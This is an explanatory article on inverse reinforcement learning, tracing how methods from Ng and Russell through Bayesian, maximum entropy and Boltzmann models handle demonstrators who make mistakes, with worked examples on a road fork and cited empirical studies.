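# The near-rationality assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, from Ng and Russell to Boltzmann models

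## What did the first methods assume about the person being watched?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer first writes a reward function, which gives each situation a number for how desirable it is, and a program then learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function for chess is easy to write, since a win can count 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Few people could write one for good driving, but many drive well, so it may be easier to record them and infer the reward from the recordings. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a Google Maps project that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, the largest published application that they know of.

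Every such inference rests on an assumption about the demonstrator, the person or agent whose behaviour is observed. If drivers always take the route they like best, each trip is firm evidence of their tastes, but if they sometimes miss a turning, somebody has to decide which trips were mistakes. Two early papers co-written by Andrew Ng, from 2000 and 2004, differ sharply in what they assume about the demonstrator.

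### The problem and its inverse

Both papers describe a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor, gamma, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by gamma^t, so later rewards count for less.

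A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total discounted reward from starting in that state and following the policy. Q*(s,a) is the expected total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. An optimal policy selects an action with the highest Q* in every state.

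A fork in a road is about the smallest useful example. From state 0, action a1 leads to state 1 and action a2 leads to state 2, and the person then stays there forever. The rewards in the three states are R0, R1 and R2, and gamma is 0.9. Staying in state 1 from the next step onwards is worth (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ...)R1 = 9R1, so Q*(0,a1) = R0 + 9R1. Likewise, Q*(0,a2) = R0 + 9R2. Anyone who knows the rewards can therefore find the better action by comparing R1 with R2.

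In the inverse problem, the analyst doesn't know the rewards but has the demonstrator's policy, or a record of the states visited and actions taken. If the demonstrator takes a1, this suggests that R1 is larger than R2 only if the analyst assumes that the demonstrator tends to choose what is better for them. If the demonstrator chose by tossing a coin, the choice would give no information about the rewards, and if they reliably chose the worse branch, it would imply that R2 is larger. The analyst therefore needs a demonstrator model, which is an assumed link between a reward function and the behaviour it produces. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, treat such a model as a requirement for any inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, and observe that the common models all assume the demonstrator is optimal, perhaps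 with some noise.

### Ng and Russell: a demonstrator who makes no mistakes

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) made the simplest assumption, that the demonstrator acts optimally. They defined the task as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", which means the demonstrator only ever takes actions with the highest Q*.

Their central result characterises every reward that could lie behind a given policy. Relabel the actions so that the demonstrator's choice in each state has the name a1. The policy is then optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

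(P_a1 − P_a)(I − gamma P_a1)^−1 R ≥ 0 in every component.

R is the list of unknown rewards, one for each state. P_a is a table of probabilities whose row i shows where action a leads from state i, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix counterpart of the number 1. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) derive the condition in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*. If the demonstrator always takes a1, the list of state values V satisfies V = R + gamma P_a1 V, which means that the value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of wherever a1 leads. Solving for V gives (I − gamma P_a1)^−1 R, the part of the formula that converts rewards into long-run values. The first bracket compares the next state under a1 with the next state under a. The condition requires that the demonstrator could not gain in any state by swapping a1 for another action once and then going back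 to a1.

In the fork, the two actions differ only at state 0, and the condition reduces to 10R1 − 10R2 ≥ 0. The factor is 10, not 9, because the comparison starts at the next step, before discounting. Someone who always takes a1 has shown only that R1 is at least R2. R0 could have any value, and R1 could equal R2 or exceed it by any amount.

Setting every reward to zero always passes the test, because the left-hand side is then zero whatever the policy. Any constant reward also passes, because no action can be a mistake if all states are equally good. Even after an analyst excludes these rewards, others can fit the same behaviour equally well. Rawat and Rust describe a family of them, built by assigning an arbitrary number h(s) to each state and adding to the reward for each action the discounted h expected at the next state, minus h at the current one. These additions cancel along any path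 except for a term fixed by the starting point, so the best policy stays the same. In a new environment, where actions lead to different states, the additions no longer cancel, and two rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can lead to different best policies.

Ng and Russell needed another rule to pick one reward from the many. They preferred rewards that gave the demonstrator's action the largest total margin over the next-best action, summed across all states. From this total they subtracted a penalty, lambda times the sum of the absolute rewards (the L1 norm), which favours simple rewards that are zero in most states. They also capped the size of any single reward at Rmax, which stops the margin from growing without limit. The result is a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

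In the fork example, the programme maximises 10(R1 − R2) − lambda(|R0| + |R1| + |R2|). With lambda below 10, the solution is R1 = Rmax, R2 = −Rmax and R0 = 0, and with lambda above 10 it is zero everywhere. The demonstrator's choice reveals only the order of R1 and R2, and the analyst determines the rest by choosing lambda and Rmax.

The rule can still do well on larger problems if the demonstrator is optimal. Zhu and colleagues gave the programme the optimal policy for a 16 by 16 grid in which one move in ten went in a random direction. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means the same pattern and unrelated rewards score around 0. The best policy under the recovered reward matched the original in 94% of states. Since the programme only accepts rewards that make the original policy optimal, the other 6% are presumably states where different actions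 are equally good under the recovered reward.

### The tenth choice

Suppose the demonstrator at the fork takes a1 nine times out of ten and a2 once. This wouldn't be strange, since the one choice of a2 could be a slip of attention or a moment's confusion about which road is which.

Suppose the demonstrator chooses the first road nine times out of ten and the second road once. An optimal demonstrator takes a2 only if Q*(0,a2) is as high as Q*(0,a1), which means R0 + 9R2 = R0 + 9R1, so R1 = R2. The analyst can accept this result and treat the demonstrator as indifferent between the roads, or discard the tenth choice as an error and return to R1 ≥ R2, although the model gives no basis for calling it an error. Neither approach uses the proportions. If the analyst keeps every choice, splits of nine to one, five to five and one to nine all lead to R1 = R2. If the analyst keeps only the majority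 choice, a split of ninety-nine to one leads to the same conclusion as six to four.

Even perfectly consistent behaviour can cause this trouble. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify a class of problems in which, they say, no nonzero reward makes the observed policy optimal. More precisely, no reward that varies between states does, since a constant reward makes every policy optimal. Suppose there are two rooms with an open door between them, and a person always stays in whichever room they start in. Staying in either room is optimal only if that room is at least as good as the other, so the rooms must be equally good. Someone who much preferred one of the rooms might behave the same way out of inertia, but an analyst who assumes optimality and attaches rewards only to states cannot reach that explanation.

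Zhu and colleagues encountered this problem in behavioural experiments, where an animal or person often pursues a series of conflicting subgoals. Given a record of such behaviour, the original programme is likely to return a reward of zero everywhere, which they call useless to researchers. They instead divide the record into stretches, assume optimality only within each, and estimate a separate reward for each stretch. This handles inconsistency caused by changing goals, but not errors made by a demonstrator with one steady goal.

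Ng and Russell identified suboptimal actions as an important problem for further research, according to Jordan Alexander's account in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Economists who infer preferences from choices had already dealt with a similar difficulty. Rawat and Rust note that an optimal policy almost always picks a single action in each state, whereas the policies researchers estimate from data are nearly always mixed. Economists explain the variation by assuming that the person acts on something the observer cannot see, so a choice that looks inconsistent was optimal when the person made it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) analyses another case, in which a demonstrator who knows that a machine is learning from them may deliberately accept less reward to convey more information.

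Even so, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, still describe an optimal demonstrator as the typical starting point. They instead declare a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance, and keep every reward consistent with that limit. Suppose the analyst at the fork declares an average shortfall of at most 0.9 units of total discounted reward. If state 1 is better, the demonstrator errs one time in ten and loses 9(R1 − R2) each time, so R1 can exceed R2 by at most 1. If state 2 is better, the demonstrator errs nine times in ten, so R2 can exceed R1 by only about 0.11. The range favours state 1, as we would expect, and here the proportions of choices do matter. But its width depends on the declared limit, which cannot be inferred from the choices. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the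 limit may be unknown in practice and suggest tuning it.

### Abbeel and Ng: trying without necessarily succeeding

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted instead a program that could do a task as well as the person demonstrating it. They assumed only that this person "is trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise some reward function. But they required the reward to be a weighted sum of known features of the state, R(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features, each between 0 and 1, and w lists the unknown weights, whose absolute values add up to at most 1. For driving, the features might record whether the car has just hit another and which lane it is in.

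This restriction allows a whole policy to be summarised in a short list of numbers, μ, which Abbeel and Ng call the policy's feature expectations. Each number is the sum of one feature over time, discounted as before and averaged over the paths the policy might produce. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected total reward is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, w · μ. Two policies with the same μ therefore have the same expected total reward, whatever the weights are.

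The method estimates the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging over the recordings, and then searches for a policy that matches them. It starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats a loop:

1. Guess weights. Find the w under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin.
2. If that margin is no greater than a chosen tolerance epsilon, stop.
3. Otherwise use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, compute its feature expectations, add it to the collection and return to step 1.

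When the loop stops, some mixture of the policies in the collection has feature expectations within epsilon of μ_E. Following a mixture means drawing one policy at random at the start and using it throughout.

The guarantee takes one line to derive. Let w* be the demonstrator's true weights and μ the feature expectations of the mixture. The gap in performance between the two, measured by the true reward, is

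|w* · μ − w* · μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × epsilon = epsilon.

The double bars stand for ordinary length. The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the product of two lists is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second uses the limit on the weights, which keeps the length of w* at or below 1. The argument works for any μ_E, whether or not the demonstrator is optimal, and Abbeel and Ng say explicitly that they do not require optimality.

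On the fork, with a separate feature for each state, the method can match a demonstrator who takes a1 nine times in ten. This demonstrator's discounted feature totals are 8.1 for state 1 and 0.9 for state 2. If the starting policy is "always a2", the first guess at the reward puts positive weight on state 1 and negative weight on state 2, and the best policy for that guess is "always a1". The demonstrator's totals now lie between those of the two policies, so no weights make the demonstrator better than both, and the loop stops. The mixture that matches μ_E follows "always a1" with probability 0.9 and "always a2" with probability 0.1.

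The learner has copied the demonstrator's slip at exactly the same rate. If the true rewards are 1 for state 1 and 0 for the others, both earn 8.1, while someone who never slipped would earn 9. If state 2 is the one worth 1 instead, and the demonstrator gets it wrong nine times in ten, both earn 0.9 out of a possible 9, and the guarantee still holds. A designer picking from the collection by hand could choose "always a1" and do better than the demonstrator, but only if they already knew which road was the good one.

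Abbeel and Ng state that their method need not recover the demonstrator's true reward, since its guarantee depends only on matching feature expectations. Whether this matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitation, where a wrong reward is harmless if the resulting behaviour is good, from preference elicitation, where the goal is to learn the reward itself. Abbeel and Ng solved a version of the imitation problem, but because they assume less about the demonstrator, their method can infer little about what the demonstrator wants.

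### The two tests

Abbeel and Ng first tried the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square blocks with one feature for each. A few randomly chosen blocks carried rewards, and 30% of attempted moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. The learner approached the demonstrator's performance after only a few recorded journeys, far fewer than three simpler methods needed, including one that just copied the demonstrator's action in the same state. It also needed far fewer than the roughly 100,000 that their formula gives for a problem of this size, if the gap between learner and demonstrator is to be at most a tenth of the largest possible total reward, with 95% confidence. The demonstrator in this test followed the optimal policy, so the result is evidence that the method needs little data, but it doesn't show how the method copes with mistakes.

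The second test did include bad behaviour. One of the researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, on a motorway where all the other cars were slower. The "nice" style put avoiding collisions first, and the "nasty" style aimed to hit as many cars as possible. Another bad style kept to the middle lane and ignored the other cars, hitting any in its way. The features recorded the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds of the loop, the researchers chose a policy for each style by inspection.

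The learner's driving looked like the demonstrator's in all five styles. In the nasty style, the demonstrator scored 0.117 on the collision feature and the learner scored 0.133. In the nice style, they scored zero and 0.0001. The weights behind the chosen policies mostly made sense as well. Collisions had a weight of −0.077 in the nice style and +0.234 in the nasty one. But the collision weight was also slightly positive, at 0.009, for the driver who ignored other cars, even though that driver was not trying to hit anyone. Abbeel and Ng caution that their theory guarantees nothing about the weights.

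In the nasty case, the positive weight on collisions was correct because the researcher at the wheel was hitting cars on purpose. But the method uses only the feature expectations, μ_E, from a demonstration. A clumsy driver who was trying hard to avoid the other cars, but hit them just as often from the same lanes and distances, would have produced the same μ_E. The method would then have derived the same weights, making that driver appear to like collisions too.

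## How did Bayesian and maximum entropy methods allow for mistakes?

An analyst who assumes optimal choices can't use the tenth choice at the fork, and Abbeel and Ng's method copies it whether or not it was a mistake. "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2007) and "Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2008) instead give every action or path some chance of occurring, which rises with the reward it brings. A mistake is then unlikely rather than impossible, and how often a person makes each choice is evidence about the rewards.

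### A probability for every action

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made two assumptions about the demonstrator. The first is that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward, and isn't, for example, taking random actions in order to explore. The second is that the demonstrator's policy stays the same over time. From this they inferred that the choices are independent, so that the probability of a whole record, given a reward function R, is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. For each choice they used

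P(a | s, R) = exp(beta Q*(s,a)) / [sum over all actions b of exp(beta Q*(s,b))].

Researchers now call this demonstrator model Boltzmann rationality. The rationality parameter, beta, represents how confident the analyst is that the demonstrator picks good actions. When beta is zero, all actions are equally likely, and as beta grows the model approaches perfect optimality. In between, worse mistakes are less likely. If beta is 1, an action better by one unit of Q* is about 2.7 times as likely as the alternative, and one better by two units is about 7.4 times as likely. Ramachandran and Amir offered little defence of the exponential beyond saying that it fits their assumptions and is "easy to reason with".

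Bayes' theorem then turns the record into a judgement about rewards:

P(R | record) is proportional to P(record | R) × P(R).

P(R) is the prior, which describes how plausible each reward function was before the analyst saw any behaviour, and the left-hand side is the posterior. Suppose only two reward functions are possible at the fork, one favouring state 1 and the other favouring state 2 by the same amount, and that under either one the demonstrator takes the better road nine times in ten. If both are equally plausible at first, a single choice of a1 makes the first nine times as probable as the second. Each further a1 multiplies the odds by nine, and each a2 divides them by nine. After nine choices of a1 and one of a2, which is a mistake under the first reward function, the odds still favour that function by 9^8, or about 43 million, to one.

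Realistic problems have too many possible reward functions to list, so Ramachandran and Amir explored the posterior by random sampling. Their program moves step by step through a grid of reward functions and tends to stay where the posterior is high. The average of the samples is the estimate with the smallest expected squared error. Because the value of any fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards, the policy that is optimal for this average reward also has the highest expected value over the posterior.

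According to Ramachandran and Amir's Theorem 2, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function in the special case where the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known and the prior is Laplacian. Under a Laplacian prior, the probability of a reward falls exponentially with its absolute size. The paper gives no proof, but taking logarithms shows the connection. The log of the prior subtracts a multiple of the sum of absolute rewards, as Ng and Russell's penalty does, so the penalty amounts to a prior belief that most rewards are close to zero. The log of the odds between the demonstrator's action and the next-best one is beta times the difference in Q*, which is Ng and Russell's margin. The match is exact only if the analyst scores each choice by these odds. A full Boltzmann probability cannot exceed 1, so widening the margin raises it less and less, and the best-fitting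 rewards need not reach the cap Rmax.

The 2007 paper also treats the denominators of the choice probabilities as a constant in its formula for the posterior, although they depend on the rewards. Without the denominators, raising R2 would always make the record at the fork look more probable, even though nine choices in ten went to state 1. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) correct this in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by keeping a denominator for every choice. They also point out that the Bayesian approach works with other demonstrator models, since each model supplies a different formula for P(record | R).

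Ramachandran and Amir tested their Bayesian method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated demonstrator learned by trial and error until it was reasonably close to optimal. The other planned a fixed number of steps ahead, slightly fewer than the problem's horizon. The Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and its policies lost less value. The paper calls both improvements substantial. But both demonstrators were close to optimal, so the comparison covers only small departures from optimality.

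### Solving the fork

At the fork, Q*(0,a1) − Q*(0,a2) = 9(R1 − R2), so the Boltzmann model gives

P(a1) / P(a2) = exp(9 beta (R1 − R2)).

If the demonstrator takes a1 nine times in ten, the best fit puts the odds of a1 at 9 to 1, so 9 beta (R1 − R2) = ln 9, or about 2.197. With beta at 1, R1 exceeds R2 by 0.244. A split of 99 to 1 would raise the gap to 0.511, and a split of 6 to 4 would lower it to 0.045.

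R0 still cancels out, so its posterior is the same as its prior. If all ten choices had been a1, the fit would keep improving as the gap grew, and only the prior could keep the estimate finite.

The estimated gap also depends on beta. With beta at 2, the same nine-to-one split gives a gap of 0.122 instead of 0.244. Both pairs of numbers predict the same behaviour, so observing more choices at the fork would not help to tell them apart. The choices determine only the product of beta and the scale of the rewards. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the same ambiguity in two-player games, where a highly rational player with little at stake behaves just like an erratic one with a lot at stake. They resolve it by fixing the size of the reward weights in advance. If the analyst picks the wrong size, the estimated rationality is wrong by the same factor, but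 the estimated relative importance of the features is still correct.

The scale of the rewards doesn't matter if the goal is only to find the best policy, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves that policy unchanged. The scale matters when something else sets the units, as when an analyst compares how strongly two people want something. A Bayesian prior with a definite spread also sets the units, because it makes some sizes of reward more plausible than others. With such a prior, a wrong beta can distort the reward estimate as well as rescale it.

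In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) measured how a wrong beta affects a current Bayesian method. They simulated demonstrators in grid worlds at four levels of rationality, from random to optimal, and tested each with all four assumed values of beta. They compared how much probability the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action. With little data, the method did best when it assumed a less rational demonstrator than the real one. Overall, slightly underestimating rationality did less harm than overestimating it, probably in part because a high beta makes the method treat every slip as strong evidence about rewards. The designer still has to set beta by hand, and in the main experiments Bajgar and colleagues gave their method the true value, which nobody would know for a human demonstrator.

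### The least committed distribution over paths

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) started from Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching the demonstrator's features. They objected that many mixtures of policies match a suboptimal demonstrator equally well, and that Abbeel and Ng gave no rule for choosing among them.

Suppose three routes take 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and the recorded trips average 15 minutes. If time is the only feature, the analyst could match this average by assuming that half of the drivers take the first route and half the second, or that three quarters take the first and one quarter the third. But each assumption rules out one route completely, which the average doesn't justify.

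Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution over paths with the highest entropy among those that match. Entropy, −Σ P ln P, measures how evenly a distribution is spread. It is zero when one path is certain and highest when all paths are equally likely. In the example, the chosen distribution puts 61.6% on the shortest route, 26.8% on the middle one and 11.6% on the longest.

The exponential follows from calculus. Let f be a path's feature counts, meaning the totals of each feature along it. To maximise entropy while matching the observed average counts, attach a multiplier to each constraint: a list w for the features, and a single number m for the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to P(path) to zero gives

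−ln P(path) − 1 + w · f + m = 0, and so P(path) = exp(w · f) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all paths. If the weights w describe the reward, then w · f is the total reward of the path. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. In the example, w comes to about −0.083 per minute, so each extra ten minutes multiplies a route's probability by 0.43. The formula has no beta, because the weights absorb it.

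This derivation spreads probability over paths because the analyst assumes no more than the averages show, not because of any claim about how people make mistakes. Using the result as a model of a fallible demonstrator requires a further assumption, as does interpreting the multipliers as that person's reward.

To find the weights, the analyst maximises the probability of the recorded paths. The average log probability is w · f_obs − ln Z, where f_obs is the average of the observed feature counts. The derivative of ln Z with respect to w is the average of f under the model, so the gradient is

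observed feature counts − expected feature counts.

With w at zero, the three routes are equally likely and the expected time is 20 minutes. The observed average is 15, so the gradient is −5 and the weight on time moves below zero. It keeps falling until the model's expected time is also 15 minutes. The features then match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

### Three routes and 25 taxi drivers

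The action-level model of Ramachandran and Amir and the path-level model of Ziebart and colleagues agree at the fork, where there is only one choice to make, but they differ when one choice leads to another. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first turn. In the path-level model, each route has a probability of one third. In the action-level model, the two turns available at A have the same Q*, so each gets 50%. The two routes that share a turn then split its 50%, so they get 25% each, while the separate route keeps 50%. On the way back from B to A, the percentages change because the junctions come in a different order, although the roads are the same.

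This difference affects the inferred reward. If drivers use the three routes equally, two thirds take the shared turn, and an analyst using the action-level model concludes that this turn is better by ln 2 / beta. If drivers split 50, 25 and 25, an analyst using the path-level model concludes that the separate route is better by ln 2, or 0.69. In both cases the analyst mistakes a feature of the road layout for a preference. Which model is right depends on whether drivers choose whole routes or decide turn by turn.

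Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on 12 weeks of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each path by its road types, speeds, numbers of lanes and turns. They learned a single set of weights for all the drivers from a fifth of the usable trips and tested it on the remaining 7,403. Each model received the start and end of a trip and predicted the route. They also tested maximum margin planning, a 2006 method that searches for a reward under which the demonstrated route scores higher than every alternative by a clear margin.

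| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the real route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-level, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum entropy model did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. In predicting routes, it beat the action-level model's most likely route by only about one and a half percentage points. The difference in log probability is more impressive. If the logarithms are natural, the maximum entropy model gave the real route nearly three times the probability that the action-level model did on a typical trip.

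The study provides less evidence about mistakes. Before training, the researchers discarded about 30% of the trips because they were too short, too noisy or went round in circles too much, and some of the circling may well have been mistakes. To save computing time, they also limited the model to a set of reasonably good paths. They had no independent record of what the drivers wanted, so the results show that the weights predict routes but not whether they match the drivers' true preferences.

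### When actions have uncertain results

On the Pittsburgh road map, a given turn always leads to the same street. When actions have random results, a path depends on luck as well as choice, and the exact calculation is too large to carry out. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. They kept exp(w · f) / Z and multiplied it by the probability of each random step along the path.

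*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) uses a simple layout to show that this approximation can fail badly. A safe road reaches the goal in two steps. A shortcut reaches it in one step half the time, and otherwise ends in a trap. Suppose the goal is worth 10, the trap −100, and gamma is 0.9. The safe road is then worth 8.1, and the shortcut is worth either 9 or −90, which averages −40.5. Under the 2008 formula, the shortcut has a weight of half of exp(9) plus half of exp(−90), or about 4,050, against about 3,290 for the safe road. The model therefore predicts that the demonstrator will take the shortcut 55% of the time. Making the trap worse barely changes this prediction, because the trap's term is already close to zero.

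Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, explained that the maximum entropy formula goes wrong because it treats the demonstrator as able to choose the lucky outcome, subject to a penalty equal to the negative log of its probability. For an even chance, that penalty is only 0.69. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the formula's original heuristic derivation with a rigorous one, but this does not change its predictions about risk.

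The 2010 paper changed what the analyst maximises. Causal entropy counts only the uncertainty in each action given what the demonstrator knows at the time, so future luck cannot influence a present choice. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) puts it, this removes the "bonus entropy" that came from randomness in the environment. The solution is a recursion, which the analyst works through backwards from the last step:

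Q_soft(s,a) = R(s) + gamma × (expected V_soft of the next state)

V_soft(s) = ln [sum over all actions a of exp(Q_soft(s,a))]

P(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s)).

If the second line used an ordinary maximum, this would be the standard method for computing Q*. The "soft" version is never lower than that maximum, and it is higher when several options are good. Ramachandran and Amir's formula uses Q*, so it allows for a slip now but calculates each action's value as if the demonstrator will choose perfectly afterwards. The soft recursion calculates these values with the same randomness at every later step.

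In the trap example, the demonstrator has no choices to make after the first step, so the soft values equal the ordinary averages. The odds against the shortcut are exp(48.6) to one, so the model predicts that the demonstrator will practically never take it. In the three-route example, the shared turn leads to two equally good options and gains a bonus of ln 2, which makes it twice as likely as the other turn, so each route again has a probability of one third. Gleave and Toyer prove that the two maximum entropy models always agree when each action has only one possible result.

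Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested the new model on a simulated pursuit game with three players whose moves could fail at random. It predicted the players' actions consistently better than the 2008 treatment of chance. They also recorded five imperfect attempts to hover a simulated helicopter, which they produced by adding noise to an optimal controller. Maximum margin planning learned a poor controller from these attempts because no reward made the recorded flights optimal. The controller based on the causal entropy model did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost function. The errors in these demonstrations were random noise around the right action, the kind of mistake these models handle best.

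The soft recursion also exists outside machine learning. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) shows that, under stated assumptions, a standard transport model of how drivers choose successive roads uses the same equations. As in economics, the randomness in that model represents influences on the decision-maker that the analyst cannot observe.

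## Why did Boltzmann rationality become the default?

Ramachandran and Amir gave little defence of their exponential formula, and Ziebart and colleagues derived theirs without any claim about how people err. But *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) calls the formula the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning, and roboticists use it for self-driving cars, mobile robots and robotic arms. Convenience partly explains its popularity. There are also arguments, several older than inverse reinforcement learning, that the exponential is the right formula, though not all of them support the way analysts use it.

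### What the formula makes easy

The Boltzmann model gives every action a positive probability, so the analyst always gets an answer, even from an inconsistent record. The drawback is that no record can refute the model outright. A bad fit only produces a low probability, which the analyst has to compare with the probability of the same record under a rival model.

The formula also suits the methods used to train neural networks. At the fork, an optimal demonstrator switches from a2 to a1 as soon as R1 passes R2, and raising R1 further does not change its choice. Under the Boltzmann model, the probability of a1 rises smoothly with R1, so a program can calculate which small change in each reward would make the record more probable, make that change, and repeat.

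Boltzmann rationality uses one number, beta, to cover everything from random to near-perfect choice. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes the model as one of the simplest departures from the assumption that people are completely rational.

### What mistakes reveal

Under the Boltzmann model, how often a person chooses the worse option is evidence of how much worse it is, so an analyst can learn more from someone who sometimes makes mistakes than from someone who never does.

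Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, proved a version of this for people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer trying different genres. They first assumed only that the learner has "no regret", meaning that the average reward lost by not taking the best action from the start shrinks towards zero. An observer who copies the learner's latest choice will then do almost as well as the learner. But no method is guaranteed to recover the rewards, however long it runs, because a viewer who immediately settles on thrillers behaves the same way whether comedies are slightly worse or much worse.

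They then assumed that the learner follows the Boltzmann formula, using reward estimates that converge to the true values. The observer can count how often each action occurs and find the rewards that would produce those frequencies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the error of this method. For a single repeated choice, the observer must already know beta and the sum of all the rewards, because the observer can't infer either from the frequencies.

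With unlimited data, how much of the reward could an analyst recover? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a demonstrator who maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, which leads to the soft recursion of the maximum causal entropy model. They found that even exact knowledge of the policy leaves one free number for each state. The rewards that fit are

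R(s,a) = (1/beta) ln P(a | s) + V(s) − gamma × (expected V of the next state),

where V can be any list of state values. The policy reveals how strongly the demonstrator prefers one action to another, but not how much of that preference is for the action itself and how much is for where it leads.

Suppose the two roads at the fork may differ in reward as well as in where they lead. With beta at 1, a demonstrator who takes a1 90% of the time gives it a total advantage of 2.197. They may care only about the roads and prefer the first by 2.197, or care only about the destinations and prefer state 1 by 0.244 a step. A second demonstrator with the same rewards but less patience would show which explanation is right. If their gamma is 0.5, the destination has a weight of 1 instead of 9, so they will still take a1 90% of the time if the preference is for the road, but only 56% of the time if it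 is for the destination.

Cao and colleagues prove that an analyst can determine a reward up to an added constant by observing two demonstrators who share it but have different discount factors or face different environments. The two decision problems must differ enough, and the analyst must know beta. The fork is too simple to meet the first condition, since R0 still cancels out. An analyst who watches an optimal demonstrator in several well-chosen environments can also identify a reward that depends only on the state, except for its scale.

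The Boltzmann model gets its extra information about rewards by assuming that worse mistakes are exponentially rarer. A demonstrator who takes the wrong road one time in ten through inattention, whatever is at stake, can produce the same record as a Boltzmann demonstrator, but that error rate doesn't indicate how much worse the wrong road is. An analyst who wants to infer the size of mistakes from their frequency therefore needs a reason to believe that the exponential relationship holds.

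### One formula, two readings

At the fork, the model gives a2 a probability of 0.1. This could mean that the analyst doesn't know what the demonstrator will do next and would bet on a1 at nine to one. It could also mean that the demonstrator wants to reach state 1 but takes the wrong road one time in ten. The maximum entropy derivation supports only the first reading, but Bayesian analysts who treat a2 as an error rely on the second.

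The difference matters to anyone who acts on the inferred reward. A machine helping this person should always take a1 if a2 was a slip, but it would be wrong to overrule them if they took a2 that day to collect a friend.

### Constant odds

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a condition, now called independence of irrelevant alternatives, that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Under this condition, someone who chooses tea twice as often as coffee would still do so after the café adds juice to the menu.

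The exponential follows in a few lines if the odds between two options also depend only on the difference in their values. Write these odds as ψ(d), where d is the difference. Suppose a is better than b by d1, and b is better than c by d2. The odds of a against c equal the odds of a against b times the odds of b against c, so

ψ(d1 + d2) = ψ(d1) × ψ(d2).

If an advantage of one unit gives odds of 3 to 1, two units must give 9 to 1 and three units 27 to 1. The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(beta d).

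Luce's condition is not enough to derive the Boltzmann model without the assumption about differences. Breitmoser (2018) points out in *The Axiomatic Foundation of Logit* that the condition alone implies only that each option has a positive weight and is chosen with probability proportional to that weight. Any positive weight can be written as an exponential, but the exponent need not be the value the person gets from the option.

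Breitmoser also reviews experiments in which choices depend less closely on value than the standard formula requires. The order and labelling of options affect what people choose. Scaling up all the payoffs hardly changes how consistently people choose, although with a fixed beta it should make them much more consistent. A formula that divides each value by the range of available values fits this evidence better. An analyst who estimates beta from low-stakes choices may therefore overstate how consistently the same person chooses when the stakes are high.

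Luce's condition concerns only the pattern of the probabilities and does not explain why choices vary, so it is compatible with both readings.

### Influences the analyst cannot see

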